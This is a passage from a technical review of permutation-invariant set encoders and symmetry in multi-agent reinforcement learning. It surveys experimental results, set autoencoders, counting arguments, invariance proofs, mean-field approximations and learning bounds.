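| Task | Mean and covariance | Gradient features | Deep Sets | PointNet | Set Transformer | Frame stacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car–Flag | 80 | 90 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
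| Ant Tag | 55 | 75 | 85 | 69 | 87 | 2 |
| Lantern Ant Tag | 32 | 36 | 59 | 29 | 43 | 0 |
| Hideout Ant Tag | 29 | 73 | 75 | 75 | 73 | 73 |
| Odd–Even | 31 | 42 | 31 | 57 | 22 | 26 |
| Beacon Sweep | 22 | 94 | 97 | 98 | 21 | 24 |
| Faint Beacon | 13 | 20 | 18 | 15 | 12 | 12 |
| Diffuse Beacon | 13 | 26 | 15 | 30 | 11 | 14 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that Deep Sets, PointNet and the gradient features are the reliable choices for training from reward. The Set Transformer matches them on several tasks but fails completely on Beacon Sweep. In that task, the agent has 60 steps to visit five survivors with radio beacons, and the particles form one cluster around each survivor it has not yet visited.

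The Set Transformer's architecture can do this task. After reconstruction pretraining, the same network reached 87% of the beacons when frozen and 95% when fine-tuned. The PPO settings were the same, so Gupta and colleagues attribute the failure to how hard the network is to optimise from reward. The gradient features use a form of attention pooling and reached 94% without pretraining, so the difficulty probably lies in the Set Transformer's other layers.

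Frame stacking also failed on Beacon Sweep, although its input contained enough information to solve the task. A hand-written rule that moves towards the nearest signal in the latest frame reached all five beacons in all 300 test episodes. The signals arrived in a random order at each step, and the policy did not learn to pick the right one.

In Hideout Ant Tag, a simulated ant has to find a target in one of two dens, and a second pair of dens is deadly. The belief has the same mean and covariance whichever pair is safe, so the encoder that keeps only these statistics succeeded in 29% of episodes. The other methods in the table succeeded in 73–75%. The target is in the nearer safe den in 74% of cases, so their agents may have learned to search only that den.

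*Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a little more support to simple pooling. Its network applies self-attention without position information to the objects in a scene, then pools the results. Mean pooling worked best in the early experiments. Since this network uses self-attention too, the Set Transformer's failure on Beacon Sweep should not be taken as a general rule.

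### Results after pretraining

Pretraining changes the ranking. This table shows the Set Transformer's success rates (%) with each training signal on all of Gupta and colleagues' pretraining tasks.

| Task | Reward alone | Reconstruction, frozen | Reconstruction, fine-tuned | Prediction, frozen | Prediction, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Tag | 87 | 79 | 78 | 87 | 89 |
| Lantern Ant Tag | 43 | 40 | 44 | 36 | 45 |
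| Hideout Ant Tag | 73 | 73 | 74 | 71 | 71 |
| Odd–Even | 22 | 62 | 40 | 87 | 83 |
| Beacon Sweep | 21 | 87 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Faint Beacon | 12 | 13 | 14 | 88 | 87 |
| Diffuse Beacon | 11 | 13 | 18 | 91 | 92 |

In Odd–Even, the agent must guess a hidden whole number from 1 to 50. Every observation is a nearby number with the same parity, so the first one rules out half the candidates, and later ones narrow down the rest. Reconstruction pretraining raised the Set Transformer's success rate from 22% to 62%, but only when the encoder was frozen. Pretraining it to predict the probability of each number raised the rate to 87%, and frozen Deep Sets and PointNet encoders also reached 87%. The best possible strategy, always guessing the most probable number, succeeds 88% of the time, so all three encoders were nearly optimal.

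The three set encoders differ more clearly on the beacon tasks. The agent may rescue only one survivor and must choose the cluster with the fewest particles (Faint Beacon) or the widest spread (Diffuse Beacon). A random choice would be correct 20% of the time. After pretraining to predict the correct beacon's position, the frozen Set Transformer succeeded in 88% of Faint Beacon episodes, compared with 40% for Deep Sets and 25% for PointNet. In Diffuse Beacon, the success rates were 91%, 63% and 79%, respectively. Gupta and colleagues suggest that attention makes clusters easier to compare because it relates the particles to one another before pooling. A fusion module that compares agents' beliefs might benefit in the same way.

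These gains depend on labels that the agent would not have in operation. The labels are beacon positions taken from the simulator's hidden state, and predicting the right position solves most of the task before reinforcement learning begins. Centralised training could provide similar labels for a team, but each new task might need its own set.

All five reinforcement learning runs for a given encoder and pretraining signal started from the same pretrained weights, so the error estimates do not reflect how much the results would vary if the pretraining were repeated.

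### Why a good reconstruction can be a poor input for control

A reconstruction loss measures distance, but even a small error can change a decision. Odd–Even rescales the numbers from 1 to 50 to the range from −1 to 1, so neighbouring numbers are 0.041 apart. A decoder that shifts every particle by one number has a squared error of only 0.0017. But every particle then has the wrong parity, so any guess based on them will be wrong.

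The 64 numbers can also preserve information in a form that is hard for the policy to use. A trained decoder may be able to recover the size of each cluster from them, but the policy has to learn from reward how to extract the sizes and compare them across five clusters. This may be why reconstruction helped in Beacon Sweep, where the agent mainly needs to know where the clusters are, but barely helped in Faint Beacon.

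Gupta and colleagues also tried to make distances between the encoder's outputs match distances between the beliefs. This helped in some conditions, but not consistently.

Pretraining an encoder on task-specific prediction can make it discard too much information. In Lantern Ant Tag, the target stays out of sight for most of the episode, so the ant has to search. The encoder was trained to predict the target's position with a squared-error loss, which it could do well by keeping only the average of the possible positions. Deep Sets scored 59% when trained with reward alone, but 30% with a frozen pretrained encoder and 26% with a fine-tuned one. Reconstruction pretraining also lowered its score, to 38% with a frozen encoder and 43% with fine-tuning.

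For the three robots, the probability that each landmark is free would be a better training target than the average position of the free landmarks.

### The permutation-invariant set autoencoder

Kortvelesy, Morad and Prorok (2023), in *Permutation-Invariant Set Autoencoders with Fixed-Size Embeddings for Multi-Agent Learning*, designed an encoder and decoder that avoid the matching problem. Their encoder gives each element a key, which works like a numbered storage slot, and computes

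$$z = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \psi_{\text{key}}(k_i) \odot \psi_{\text{val}}(x_i) + \lambda_{\text{enc}}(n).$$

Here $x_i$ is an element of the set and $k_i$ is its key number. The networks $\psi_{\text{key}}$ and $\psi_{\text{val}}$ turn the key and the element into vectors of the same length, and $\odot$ multiplies them entry by entry. The last term is the cardinality embedding, which stores the number of elements. A fixed rule assigns keys based on the elements' contents, so reordering the input doesn't change the encoding.

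The decoder first estimates the number of elements from $z$. For each key number $i$ it then computes a query $q_i$, multiplies it by $z$ and passes the result through a network:

$$\hat x_i = \phi_{\text{dec}}(z \odot q_i).$$

Suppose robots A and B report the numbers 5 and 2. Their value vectors are (5, 5) and (2, 2), and their key vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Multiplying each value by its key, entry by entry, gives (5, 0) and (0, 2), which add up to (5, 2). Multiplying this sum by the query (1, 0) in the same way gives (5, 0), which recovers A's number. Without keys, the sum would be (7, 7), the same as for reports of 4 and 3. In practice the network learns the keys, and different keys can be nonzero in the same position.

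Each output corresponds to a known key, so the training program can compare it directly with the element that received that key. This avoids the matching step in some earlier set autoencoders, which use the Hungarian algorithm and take time proportional to $n^3$ to match $n$ elements.

Kortvelesy and colleagues tested the design on sets of up to 16 elements, each with six random numbers. The correlation between the original and reconstructed elements was 0.9999 with 96 numbers in $z$, just enough to store the largest set, and 0.918 with 48. A recurrent network, the next best method, scored 0.941 and 0.823. Replacing the encoder with Deep Sets or training with Hungarian matching made the results clearly worse. Assigning keys by input order gave the same accuracy, so the content-based rule guarantees invariance but doesn't improve accuracy.

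At the same ratio, storing 16 belief vectors of 128 entries each would take 2,048 numbers. Real beliefs overlap and should compress better than random numbers, but compression can change what they mean. When Kortvelesy and colleagues compressed sets of handwritten digits to a quarter of the original code size, the decoder turned a 4 into a 0, turned a 2 into a 3, and closed the loop of an open 0. The reconstructions still looked like normal digits, so the mistakes were undetectable from the reconstructions alone.

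Recovering individual elements also helps agents avoid double counting. In another experiment, each agent saw some of the objects in a scene and exchanged encoded sets with its neighbours. In every round, each agent decoded the messages, removed duplicates with a network that compares objects in pairs, and encoded what remained. The trained system could reconstruct objects outside an agent's view, and the duplicate filter made no errors, but small reconstruction errors accumulated from round to round. The objects were also distinct vectors that agents observed without noise. Noisy readings of the same landmark would be harder to recognise as duplicates.

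### One encoder for many tasks

An encoder trained only on reconstruction can serve several tasks in the same environment. In *Generalising Multi-Agent Cooperation through Task-Agnostic Communication*, Jayalath, Morad and Prorok (2024) pretrained the set autoencoder on randomly generated observations from all agents, then froze it and trained a separate policy for each task. Each agent's policy received the shared code $\hat s$ and the agent's own observation. The policy needed that observation because the code is permutation invariant and so does not identify which agent is being controlled.

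They also proved a bound on the cost of imperfect reconstruction. If the joint observation determines the true state $s$, and the value function $V$ never changes faster than a constant $K$ times the change in the state, then

$$|V(s) - V(\hat s)| \le K\,|s - \hat s|.$$

This is consistent with the failures in the particle study. If a small change in the state reverses the best decision, $K$ is large, and the bound allows a large loss even when the reconstruction is nearly perfect.

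In one cooking task and two tasks with simulated robots, agents using the frozen encoder earned more reward than agents that did not communicate. They also earned more than agents using an encoder that had been trained with reward from a related task. Jayalath and colleagues did not test an encoder trained with reward from the same task, so the experiment shows that an encoder trained by reconstruction transfers better to a new task, but not that reconstruction is the best training signal when the task is known.

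The reconstruction error can also be used to detect abnormal inputs. An error more than three standard deviations above the pretraining average reliably indicated an unfamiliar number of agents or an agent whose observations had become noise.

Later work often replaces or supplements reconstruction with a contrastive loss, which makes the codes of related situations similar and those of unrelated situations different. In *TACTIC*, Yu, Mishra and colleagues (2025) train each agent to combine its observation and incoming messages into a code close to that of the full state from its own viewpoint, then freeze the communication networks. In a five-agent StarCraft battle, policies trained with a fifth of the normal sight range and tested with five times the normal range won 41% of battles. Each of the four competing methods won less than 10%.

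Yu and colleagues also used a reconstruction loss and a loss for predicting how the situation changes. Removing either one had little effect on performance, but removing both reduced it greatly. The contrastive loss treats moments close together in the same episode as related, so a code could keep this loss low by identifying the episode while omitting details that the policy needs. The other two losses make that shortcut less useful.

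*SCALE-COMM* (Abouelyazid and Hammad, 2026) also found a gap between representation quality and performance. Its codes scored 98% on a retrieval test of how well they preserve the identity of warehouse tasks, compared with 66–69% for three alternatives. But robots using its codes made 37.2 deliveries per episode, only about 5–6% more than the 35.1 to 35.3 made with the alternatives. The robots exchanged no messages while acting, so this experiment tests the codes but not communication.

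### Predicting agents that are out of sight

*Structural Inference under Hidden Agents* compares encoders on a task closer to belief fusion. The system receives the movements of five visible bodies connected by springs and has to reconstruct the movements of two hidden ones. The paper reports these mean squared errors after training on the hidden bodies' true movements.

| Encoder | Error |
|---|---|
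| Set Transformer | 0.0056 |
| Standard transformer | 0.011 |
| Ordinary feed-forward network | 0.012 |
| Graph neural network | 0.016 |
| Slot attention | 0.016 |

The Set Transformer roughly halved the error of the next best encoder. The paper gives one error value per encoder, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because the Set Transformer's error varied by less than 1% across five training runs in a similar test with three hidden bodies. According to the paper, the comparison does not show which feature of the architecture caused the improvement. Order-invariance alone cannot explain it, because graph neural networks and slot attention can also process sets regardless of order.

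The training signal mattered much more than the choice of encoder. In three other versions of the system, the network that reconstructs the hidden bodies learned only from errors in predicting the visible bodies' future movements. Two of these versions used a forecasting network pretrained on the movements of all the bodies, including the hidden ones. With two hidden bodies, the three versions had reconstruction errors of 0.31 to 0.36, at least 55 times the error with direct supervision. Good predictions of the visible bodies evidently did not require a correct representation of the hidden ones.

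## Why ignoring order makes the learning problem smaller

The encoders compared in the experiments so far differed in more than how they treat order, so those experiments could not measure the effect of order-invariance alone. Theory can isolate part of that effect, starting with the number of situations a network has to tell apart.

### Counting team states

Suppose each of $N$ agents is in one of $k$ local states, such as $k$ positions on the floor. A list with one entry per agent can then take $k^N$ values. If order does not matter, a team state is just the number of agents in each local state. To count these, put $N$ dots in a row and use $k-1$ bars to split them into $k$ groups. The row has $N+k-1$ places, and choosing the places of the bars fixes the state, so the number of unordered team states is

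$$\binom{N+k-1}{k-1}.$$

For three robots and two local states, the eight lists reduce to four cases: zero, one, two or three robots in the first state.

| Local states $k$ | Agents $N$ | Ordered | Unordered | Saving | $N!$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1,024 | 11 | 93 | 3,628,800 |
| 10 | 10 | 10,000,000,000 | 92,378 | 108,251 | 3,628,800 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10³⁰ | 2.9 × 10²³ | 3,470,000 | 3,628,800 |
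| 10 | 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 4.3 × 10¹² | 2.3 × 10⁸⁷ | 9.3 × 10¹⁵⁷ |

The saving is at most a factor of $N!$, the number of orderings, and is often far smaller. Exchanging two agents in the same state doesn't change the list, so if $n_1, \dots, n_k$ agents are in the $k$ local states, $N!/(n_1! \cdots n_k!)$ different lists describe the situation. *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* (2026) gives an example with actions instead of states. If 8 of 12 agents choose one action and 4 choose another, there are 495 different lists, while 12! is about 479 million. The saving approaches $N!$ only when agents rarely share a state. Ten agents are all in different states in 0.036% of lists when $k = 10$, and in about 96% when $k = 1{,}000$.

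For fixed $k$, the unordered count equals $(N+1)(N+2)\cdots(N+k-1)/(k-1)!$, a polynomial in $N$ of degree $k-1$, whereas $k^N$ grows exponentially. *Permutation Invariant Policy Optimization for Mean-Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2021) derives the same count for its networks, multiplied by factors for the acting agent's own state and action. Polynomial growth can still be steep. With ten local states, doubling a large team multiplies the count by nearly $2^9 = 512$.

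Ignoring order helps less with belief vectors. Even if each of a vector's 128 entries could take only two values, the vector would have 2¹²⁸ possible states. Two robots would almost never have the same vector, so ignoring order would reduce the number of possible inputs by a factor of nearly $N!$. For three robots, that is a factor of about 6, applied to about 4 × 10¹¹⁵ ordered lists. The number of sets that remain, about $k^N/N!$, is still astronomical. Any network that learns from a realistic amount of data must therefore also generalise between similar beliefs, which the counting argument does not cover.

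### The best value does not depend on order

A smaller search space helps only if it still contains a good solution. For exchangeable agents and a fully observed state, the optimal value is always in it. Exchangeability means that for every reordering $P$,

$$T(Ps, P\mathbf{a}, Ps') = T(s, \mathbf{a}, s'), \qquad R(Ps, P\mathbf{a}) = R(s, \mathbf{a}).$$

Let $Q_m(s, \mathbf{a})$ be the best discounted reward the team can collect in $m$ steps if it starts with joint action $\mathbf{a}$. Then $Q_0 = 0$, and

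$$Q_{m+1}(s, \mathbf{a}) = R(s, \mathbf{a}) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s, \mathbf{a}, s') \max_{\mathbf{a}'} Q_m(s', \mathbf{a}').$$

$Q_0$ is invariant because it is constant. Suppose that $Q_m$ is also invariant. Since $Ps'$ runs through all team states as $s'$ does, the sum in $Q_{m+1}(Ps, P\mathbf{a})$ can run over $Ps'$ instead, and the maximum can likewise run over $P\mathbf{a}'$. The reward, the transition probability and $Q_m$ do not change when $P$ is applied to all their arguments, so $Q_{m+1}(Ps, P\mathbf{a}) = Q_{m+1}(s, \mathbf{a})$. By induction, every $Q_m$ is invariant. For $\gamma < 1$ and bounded rewards, the functions $Q_m$ converge to the optimal action value $Q^*$, so $Q^*$ and the optimal team value $V^*(s) = \max_{\mathbf{a}} Q^*(s, \mathbf{a})$ are also invariant.

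Li and colleagues state this result, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) prove it in *Relational Reasoning via Set Transformers*, using the fact that the equation for $Q^*$ has only one solution. An invariant critic can therefore represent the optimal value, provided the network is otherwise flexible enough.

The same holds for the policy, but several joint actions can be equally good, as when two robots in the same place must split up between two landmarks. A central controller can choose one of the best joint actions at random, and this rule treats all orderings alike. Robots that choose independently may both go to the same landmark, a problem that a later section covers. In control theory, Sanjari, Saldi and Yüksel (2024), in *Decentralized Exchangeable Stochastic Dynamic Teams in Continuous-time, their Mean-Field Limits*, prove that a finite exchangeable team with centralised information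 has an optimal policy that ignores order. For identical, independent policies, they prove only approximate optimality in large teams.

For teams without shared information, *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018) averages the agents' policies over all permutations to obtain a symmetric one. This works if the problem is convex, so that the average of two good actions is at least as good as the two are on average. Without convexity, averaging can fail. For example, if a robot can go east to cover one landmark or west to cover another, the average of the two actions is to stay in the middle, where it covers neither.

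Slight differences between the agents do limited damage, but it accumulates over time. Suppose a reordering changes the reward by at most $\epsilon$, and the change in transition probabilities shifts the expected value of the next state by at most $\delta$. *Leveraging Partial Symmetry for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that

$$|Q^*(s, \mathbf{a}) - Q^*(Ps, P\mathbf{a})| \le \frac{\epsilon + \gamma\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

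With $\epsilon = \delta = 0.1$, the limit is 1.9 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 19.9 for $\gamma = 0.99$. An invariant critic assigns both orderings the same value, so its error on at least one of them is at least half the true difference.

### Averaging over orderings

A second argument concerns prediction error. Take any predictor $f$, such as a critic that reads the robots as a list, and average its outputs over all orderings:

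$$\bar f(X) = \frac{1}{N!} \sum_P f(PX).$$

The result is invariant. If the loss $\ell$ is convex in the prediction, as squared error is, Jensen's inequality states that the loss of an average is at most the average of the losses:

$$\ell\big(\bar f(X), y\big) \le \frac{1}{N!} \sum_P \ell\big(f(PX), y\big).$$

Now take the expectation over the data. If the data distribution is symmetric, so that $(PX, y)$ has the same distribution as $(X, y)$, every term on the right has the same expectation. This gives

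$$\mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(\bar f(X), y\big) \le \mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(f(X), y\big),$$

so averaging cannot raise the expected loss.

The toy critic in the first section returned 2.3, 2.2, 2.1, 1.9, 1.8 and 1.7 for the six orderings of one situation. If the true value is 2.5, its mean squared error over the orderings is 0.297. Averaging the six outputs gives a critic that always returns 2.0, with a squared error of 0.25. The difference of 0.047 is the variance of the six outputs. Averaging always reduces the mean squared error by this variance, so it removes exactly the error due to order. It also changes the critic's weights from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 1/3 each, so the critic has one free weight instead of three.

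*A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (2019) relates this argument to the Rao–Blackwell theorem, a classical result in statistics about improving an estimate by averaging out irrelevant detail. Jensen's inequality alone guarantees only that averaging does no harm. In *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, Elesedy and Zaidi (2021) proved that the gain is strictly greater than zero for linear models.

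The argument requires both an invariant target and symmetric data. Suppose a program always sorts the robots by distance, largest first, and the critic has to predict the largest distance. The target is invariant, but the sorted data are not symmetric. A predictor that returns the first entry is always correct. For distances of 3, 2 and 1, averaging that predictor over all orderings gives 2 instead of 3. Another invariant function, the maximum, would have been correct, but the argument compares a predictor only with its own average.

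A loss that counts wrong decisions is not convex. If outputs above 0.5 are correct and a classifier outputs 0.55 for five orderings and 0 for the sixth, it is wrong for one ordering in six. Averaging its outputs gives 0.458, which is wrong for every ordering. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) constructs a similar counterexample. In reinforcement learning, the argument therefore applies to a critic's squared error on fixed targets, but not directly to the reward a policy earns.

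Training on shuffled lists is weaker than averaging the outputs, because it averages only the loss, and the network can still depend on order. Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues (2020) demonstrated the difference with rotations in *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks*. They trained a network on handwritten digits turned by multiples of 90 degrees. Its outputs came to vary little when they rotated a digit, but its outputs for pictures of clothing varied more with rotation as training continued.

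Averaging over the 3.6 million orderings of ten agents is impractical, but a set encoder produces an order-invariant output in a single pass. Lyle and colleagues tested such a layered network on household objects represented as unordered points, though they leave the theory to future work. A fully connected network had a training error of 0.2% and a test error of 65%. The order-invariant network had a training error of 24% and a test error of 24.5%. It fitted the training data far less closely, but it performed almost as well on new objects as on the training data. A network invariant to only some reorderings had a test error of 24.8%, so most of the benefit did not require full invariance.

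They also computed PAC-Bayes bounds, which are upper limits on the test error based on the training error and how far training moved the distribution of the weights from its starting point. The bound was 0.533 for the invariant network and 1.75 for the fully connected one. The second bound is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1.

### A transformer that learns from fixed data

Zhang and colleagues use PAC-Bayes bounds to analyse a set transformer that estimates the value of a team's joint action. They study offline learning, in which the algorithm learns from $n$ recorded transitions and cannot collect more. Each transition contains the full state of all agents, the joint action, the reward and the next state. Their theorems bound the suboptimality gap, which is the difference in expected reward between the best policy in a given class and the learned one.

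With fixed data, the algorithm cannot discover by trial that it has overrated an action, so it has to be pessimistic. For each candidate policy, it considers all transformers whose value estimates are roughly consistent with the data and takes the lowest estimate. It then picks the policy whose lowest estimate is highest. With probability at least $1-\delta$, up to a constant factor and a separate term for the network's approximation error, the gap is at most

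$$\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma} \sqrt{\frac{C}{n}\left( m L^2 d^2 \log\frac{m d L \bar B n}{V_{\max}} + \log\frac{2\,\mathcal{N}(\Pi)}{\delta} \right)}.$$

The network has depth $L$ and width $m$. $\bar B$ limits the size of its weights, and $d$ is the number of entries per agent. $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value, $C$ measures how well the data cover the best policy's behaviour, and $\mathcal{N}(\Pi)$ is the number of policies needed to approximate every policy in the class.

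The team size $N$ does not appear in the PAC-Bayes bound because the argument behind it measures complexity through the network's parameters. All agents share the same weights, so a larger team adds no parameters. An earlier analysis that Zhang and colleagues cite measured complexity through the functions the network can represent, and its bound grew with $\log N$.

Three of the symbols can still implicitly depend on $N$. The first is $V_{\max}$. In the cooperative navigation task that Zhang and colleagues use for testing, the reward sums distances over $N$ landmarks, so the largest possible value grows with the team unless the designer rescales the reward. The second is $\mathcal{N}(\Pi)$. If the agents share a smooth local policy with $p$ parameters, small differences in each agent's behaviour add up over the team, and $\log \mathcal{N}(\Pi)$ grows roughly as $p \log(nN)$. A class of arbitrary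 joint policies could be much larger.

Coverage is the most serious of the three. $C$ is at most the largest ratio between how often the best policy produces a joint state and action and how often the data contain it. In a one-step problem where each agent in the data independently chose its best action 90% of the time, this ratio is $(1/0.9)^N$, which is 2.9 for ten agents and about 37,600 for a hundred. Since the bound depends on $C/n$, the larger team could need about 13,000 times as much data. $C$ can be smaller than this ratio, because it counts only errors that the transformers in the class can make, but the theorem assumes that it is finite.

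*Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent* (2026) describes the same exponential growth for games in which the data must cover all joint deviations. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states that no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the policy that collected the data if the data miss part of what the best policy does. An invariant network lets one recorded situation cover all its reorderings, but it cannot supply a combination of actions that the data do not contain in any order.

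Zhang and colleagues also analyse a model-based method, which learns to predict every agent's next state and then plans with the predictions. Its bound contains $\sqrt{\log(N \cdots)}$ because the model has to predict $N$ agents instead of one team value. The bound grows slowly with $N$. If the other factors inside the logarithm multiply to a million, going from 3 to 300 agents raises it by about 14%. The bound also has a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, compared with $1/(1-\gamma)$ for the first method. The proof assumes that some transformer in the class describes the dynamics exactly, apart from Gaussian noise.

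Another theorem shows that a Deep Sets encoder can need a width that grows exponentially with $d$ to approximate a simple self-attention function. This holds when both of the encoder's networks have one hidden layer and the team is large enough. Such an encoder is piecewise linear, and its number of pieces grows only polynomially with its width, but the attention function curves so sharply that approximating it takes exponentially many pieces.

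The theorem concerns shallow networks and a function chosen for its curvature, so it does not show that the value of a real team is hard for Deep Sets. Its version of attention also omits the usual factor $1/\sqrt{d}$, and with that factor the same proof would give an exponential in $\sqrt{d}$. Gupta and colleagues found that Deep Sets was often the more reliable encoder when reward was the only training signal.

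### The mean-field approximation

Mean-field methods simplify the problem further by treating the other agents as a crowd. Li and colleagues start from an exact statement. For exchangeable agents, the value from one agent's viewpoint depends only on its own state $s$ and on the empirical distribution $\hat p$ of the others, meaning the fraction of them in each local state:

$$V(s, \text{others}) = g(s, \hat p).$$

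If the team size is known, this discards only the agents' order. The next step is an approximation because it replaces $\hat p$ with the distribution of an infinite population. With $k$ local states, describing that distribution takes $k-1$ numbers, however many agents there are.

This step assumes that the agents are exchangeable, that each has little influence on the others, and that the population is large (Carmona and Laurière, 2026, *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning*). The error in an average over $N$ agents typically shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$. If each robot independently heads west with probability 0.5, the fraction heading west has a standard deviation of 0.29 for three robots, 0.05 for a hundred and 0.005 for ten thousand. Carmona and Laurière cite a theorem that gives the same rate for the error in a policy's expected reward when there are finitely many states and actions and no random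 shocks hit all agents at once.

The mean-field approximation discards the effect of individuals. In a population of a thousand, one robot changes the distribution by 0.001, so a smooth mean-field value barely changes, even though in the real team that robot may be the only one near the last free landmark. The approximation also removes chance dependencies between particular agents, such as B and C being on a collision course. Self-attention takes the actual team members as input and can compare B with C directly before pooling the results. Whether information from that comparison is kept depends on the pooling step, and the network of Zhang and colleagues also ends with a plain mean.

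Li and colleagues combine the approximation with a Deep Sets actor and critic that use mean pooling. They prove that after $K$ rounds of training, the best policy so far is within a constant times $1/\sqrt{K}$ of the optimum. More agents help because each one is another sample of the population, so the sampling error falls as the number of agents $N$ grows. However, $N$ has to grow as $K^3$. Halving the bound therefore takes 4 times as many rounds and 64 times as many agents, and it also takes an actor network 4,096 times as wide.

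The proof also assumes that the agents are independent samples from the population and that the critic can represent the value of every policy in the class. In the two-layer version analysed by Li and colleagues, the critic is an average of terms that each involve one other agent. Such an average cannot represent the fact that a landmark needs only one robot, because a second robot there contributes as much as the first. Zhang and colleagues point out that the theorem concerns the infinite population and does not bound the error for the finite team.

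That error can be large. Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, prove that mean-field solutions can be poor or uninformative approximations of games with $N$ players if the only assumption is that dynamics and rewards change at a limited rate. Their result covers games where each player has its own reward, so it suggests, but doesn't prove, that cooperative teams can have the same problem.

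### Symmetry in more recent theory

*Reinforcement Learning Using Known Invariances* (Cioba, Kayal et al., 2025) studies the regret of a single agent that explores a fully observed world with known symmetries. Regret is the total reward lost during learning compared with the best policy. When the agent learns a separate value for each state and action, the relevant size of the problem is the number of classes that remain after merging symmetric cases. The standard regret bound grows with the square root of this size, so a 108,251-fold reduction, as for $k = N = 10$, would lower the bound by a factor of about 329.

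Cioba and colleagues also analyse kernel methods, which generalise between similar situations, and there the bound falls in proportion to the number of symmetries. For $N$ exchangeable agents there would be $N!$ symmetries, but the reduction depends on an assumption about how fast the kernel's eigenvalues shrink. In experiments with groups of two and eight symmetries, the invariant method had lower regret, though in short runs the advantage was sometimes smaller than predicted. They leave approximate symmetries to future work.

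### From full states to belief vectors

A fusion module receives belief vectors instead of states. The optimal value stays invariant under this change if two further conditions hold. First, the observation probabilities and the starting distribution must also be symmetric, so that reordering the agents' histories only reorders what those histories imply about the world. Second, the agents must share one belief network, so that equal histories give equal vectors. If A and B had separately trained networks, the same vector could represent different beliefs, and swapping their vectors would change the situation.

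The guarantees about the amount of data are harder to extend to belief vectors. They require the network's input to determine the distribution of what happens next, up to a small error. Belief vectors may not meet this requirement, because the same pair of reports can come from one shared reading or from two separate ones. In Zhang and colleagues' bound, the resulting error would be part of the approximation term, which does not shrink as $n$ grows.

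Coverage also becomes harder, because the data must cover joint histories, whose number grows with every time step. The theorems also assume a fixed input, but if the belief network is still training, the same history produces a different vector from one week's data to the next.

Existing theory covers only parts of the partially observed problem. *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* (2026) proves regret bounds for a single agent that acts on a particle belief, including a version in which offline data replace exploration. For teams, *Lifting DecPOMDPs for Nanoscale Systems* (2021) uses counts of actions and observations to describe a Dec-POMDP in memory that grows only polynomially with $N$. But a compact description can still require a large search. *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* points out that in one earlier count-based formulation, the model shrinks drastically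 while the number of possible policies explodes.

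## Measured gains and transfer to new team sizes

If ignoring order makes the learning problem smaller, an order-invariant network should learn faster than one that takes its inputs as an ordered list, and its advantage should grow with team size. Researchers have tested this since 2019, mostly with networks that combine observations instead of belief vectors. The ordering problem is the same in both cases, but these experiments don't test other difficulties of belief fusion, such as several agents repeating the same evidence.

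### A critic that ignores order

Liu and colleagues replaced the critic in MADDPG, a standard actor-critic method for teams, with the invariant network described in the first section. They kept ordinary networks for the agents' policies, so any gain had to come from better value estimates during training.

The table shows the average reward in cooperative navigation, the landmark task from the first section. The ordinary critic reads a concatenated list, and the shuffled critic is the same network trained on lists in random order. Each result averages five training runs of 60,000 episodes. Rewards closer to zero are better. The last column shows how much of the ordinary critic's gap to zero the invariant critic closed.

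| Agents | Ordinary critic | Shuffled critic | Invariant critic | Shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −363 | −362 | −356 | 2% |
| 6 | −3,943 | −4,025 | −3,383 | 14% |
| 15 | −6,490 | −6,280 | −1,999 | 69% |
| 30 | −20,722 | −21,205 | −11,363 | 45% |
| 100 | −128,100 | −128,024 | −71,495 | 44% |
| 200 | −502,349 | −509,963 | −436,215 | 13% |

With three agents, the gain could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19). It is statistically significant for every larger team, though barely so for 200 agents (p = 0.048). The advantage peaked at 15 agents, which does not follow from the counting argument. This is possibly because the policies limit how much a better critic can help, since each agent in teams of six or more observed only the five nearest agents and landmarks.

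Network size does not explain the gain in small teams, because with eight agents the ordinary critic has about 44,000 weights and the invariant one about 40,000. With 100 agents, the ordinary critic has 413,000 and the invariant one 46,000, so in large teams the invariant critic also benefits from having far fewer weights to train.

Another experiment in the paper shows that invariance alone does not always help. Liu and colleagues restricted the critic to relating each agent only to its nearest neighbours, while still ignoring the agents' order. In a task where 15 predators chase faster prey, the best policy earned 10,239 when the critic related all pairs of agents, 3,163 with six neighbours and 3,014 with two. The ordinary critic led to 4,416, more than either restricted version. But in cooperative navigation with 15 agents, even the two-neighbour critic led to a much better score than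 the ordinary one, −2,162 compared with −6,394.

In a task with four fast and four slow agents, the ordinary and invariant critics have identical scores to five digits. This looks like a copying error, so that row of the results is best ignored.

### Agent-permutation networks

A critic helps only during training. In *API*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2022) instead built the symmetry into the networks that choose the actions. They worked mainly with QMIX, in which each agent's network estimates the value of each action it could take. A mixing network combines the values of the chosen actions into one value for the team, and training fits that value to the team's reward. The agents do not need the mixing network after training.

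The tests used StarCraft battles. In 5m_vs_6m, five marines fight six, so an agent's observation can include four allies and six enemies. The same situation can then appear in 4! × 6! = 17,280 orders. Moving north should have the same value in every order, but the value of "attack enemy 2" should depend on which enemy is listed second. The network therefore needs invariant outputs for movement and equivariant outputs for attacks.

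Their preferred design, which later papers call HPN, computes

$$z = \sum_j x_j\, W(x_j),$$

where $x_j$ is a row of features describing unit $j$. A second network, called a hypernetwork, generates the weight matrix $W(x_j)$ from those features. Another hypernetwork generates the output weights for attacking each enemy from that enemy's features, which makes the attack values equivariant.

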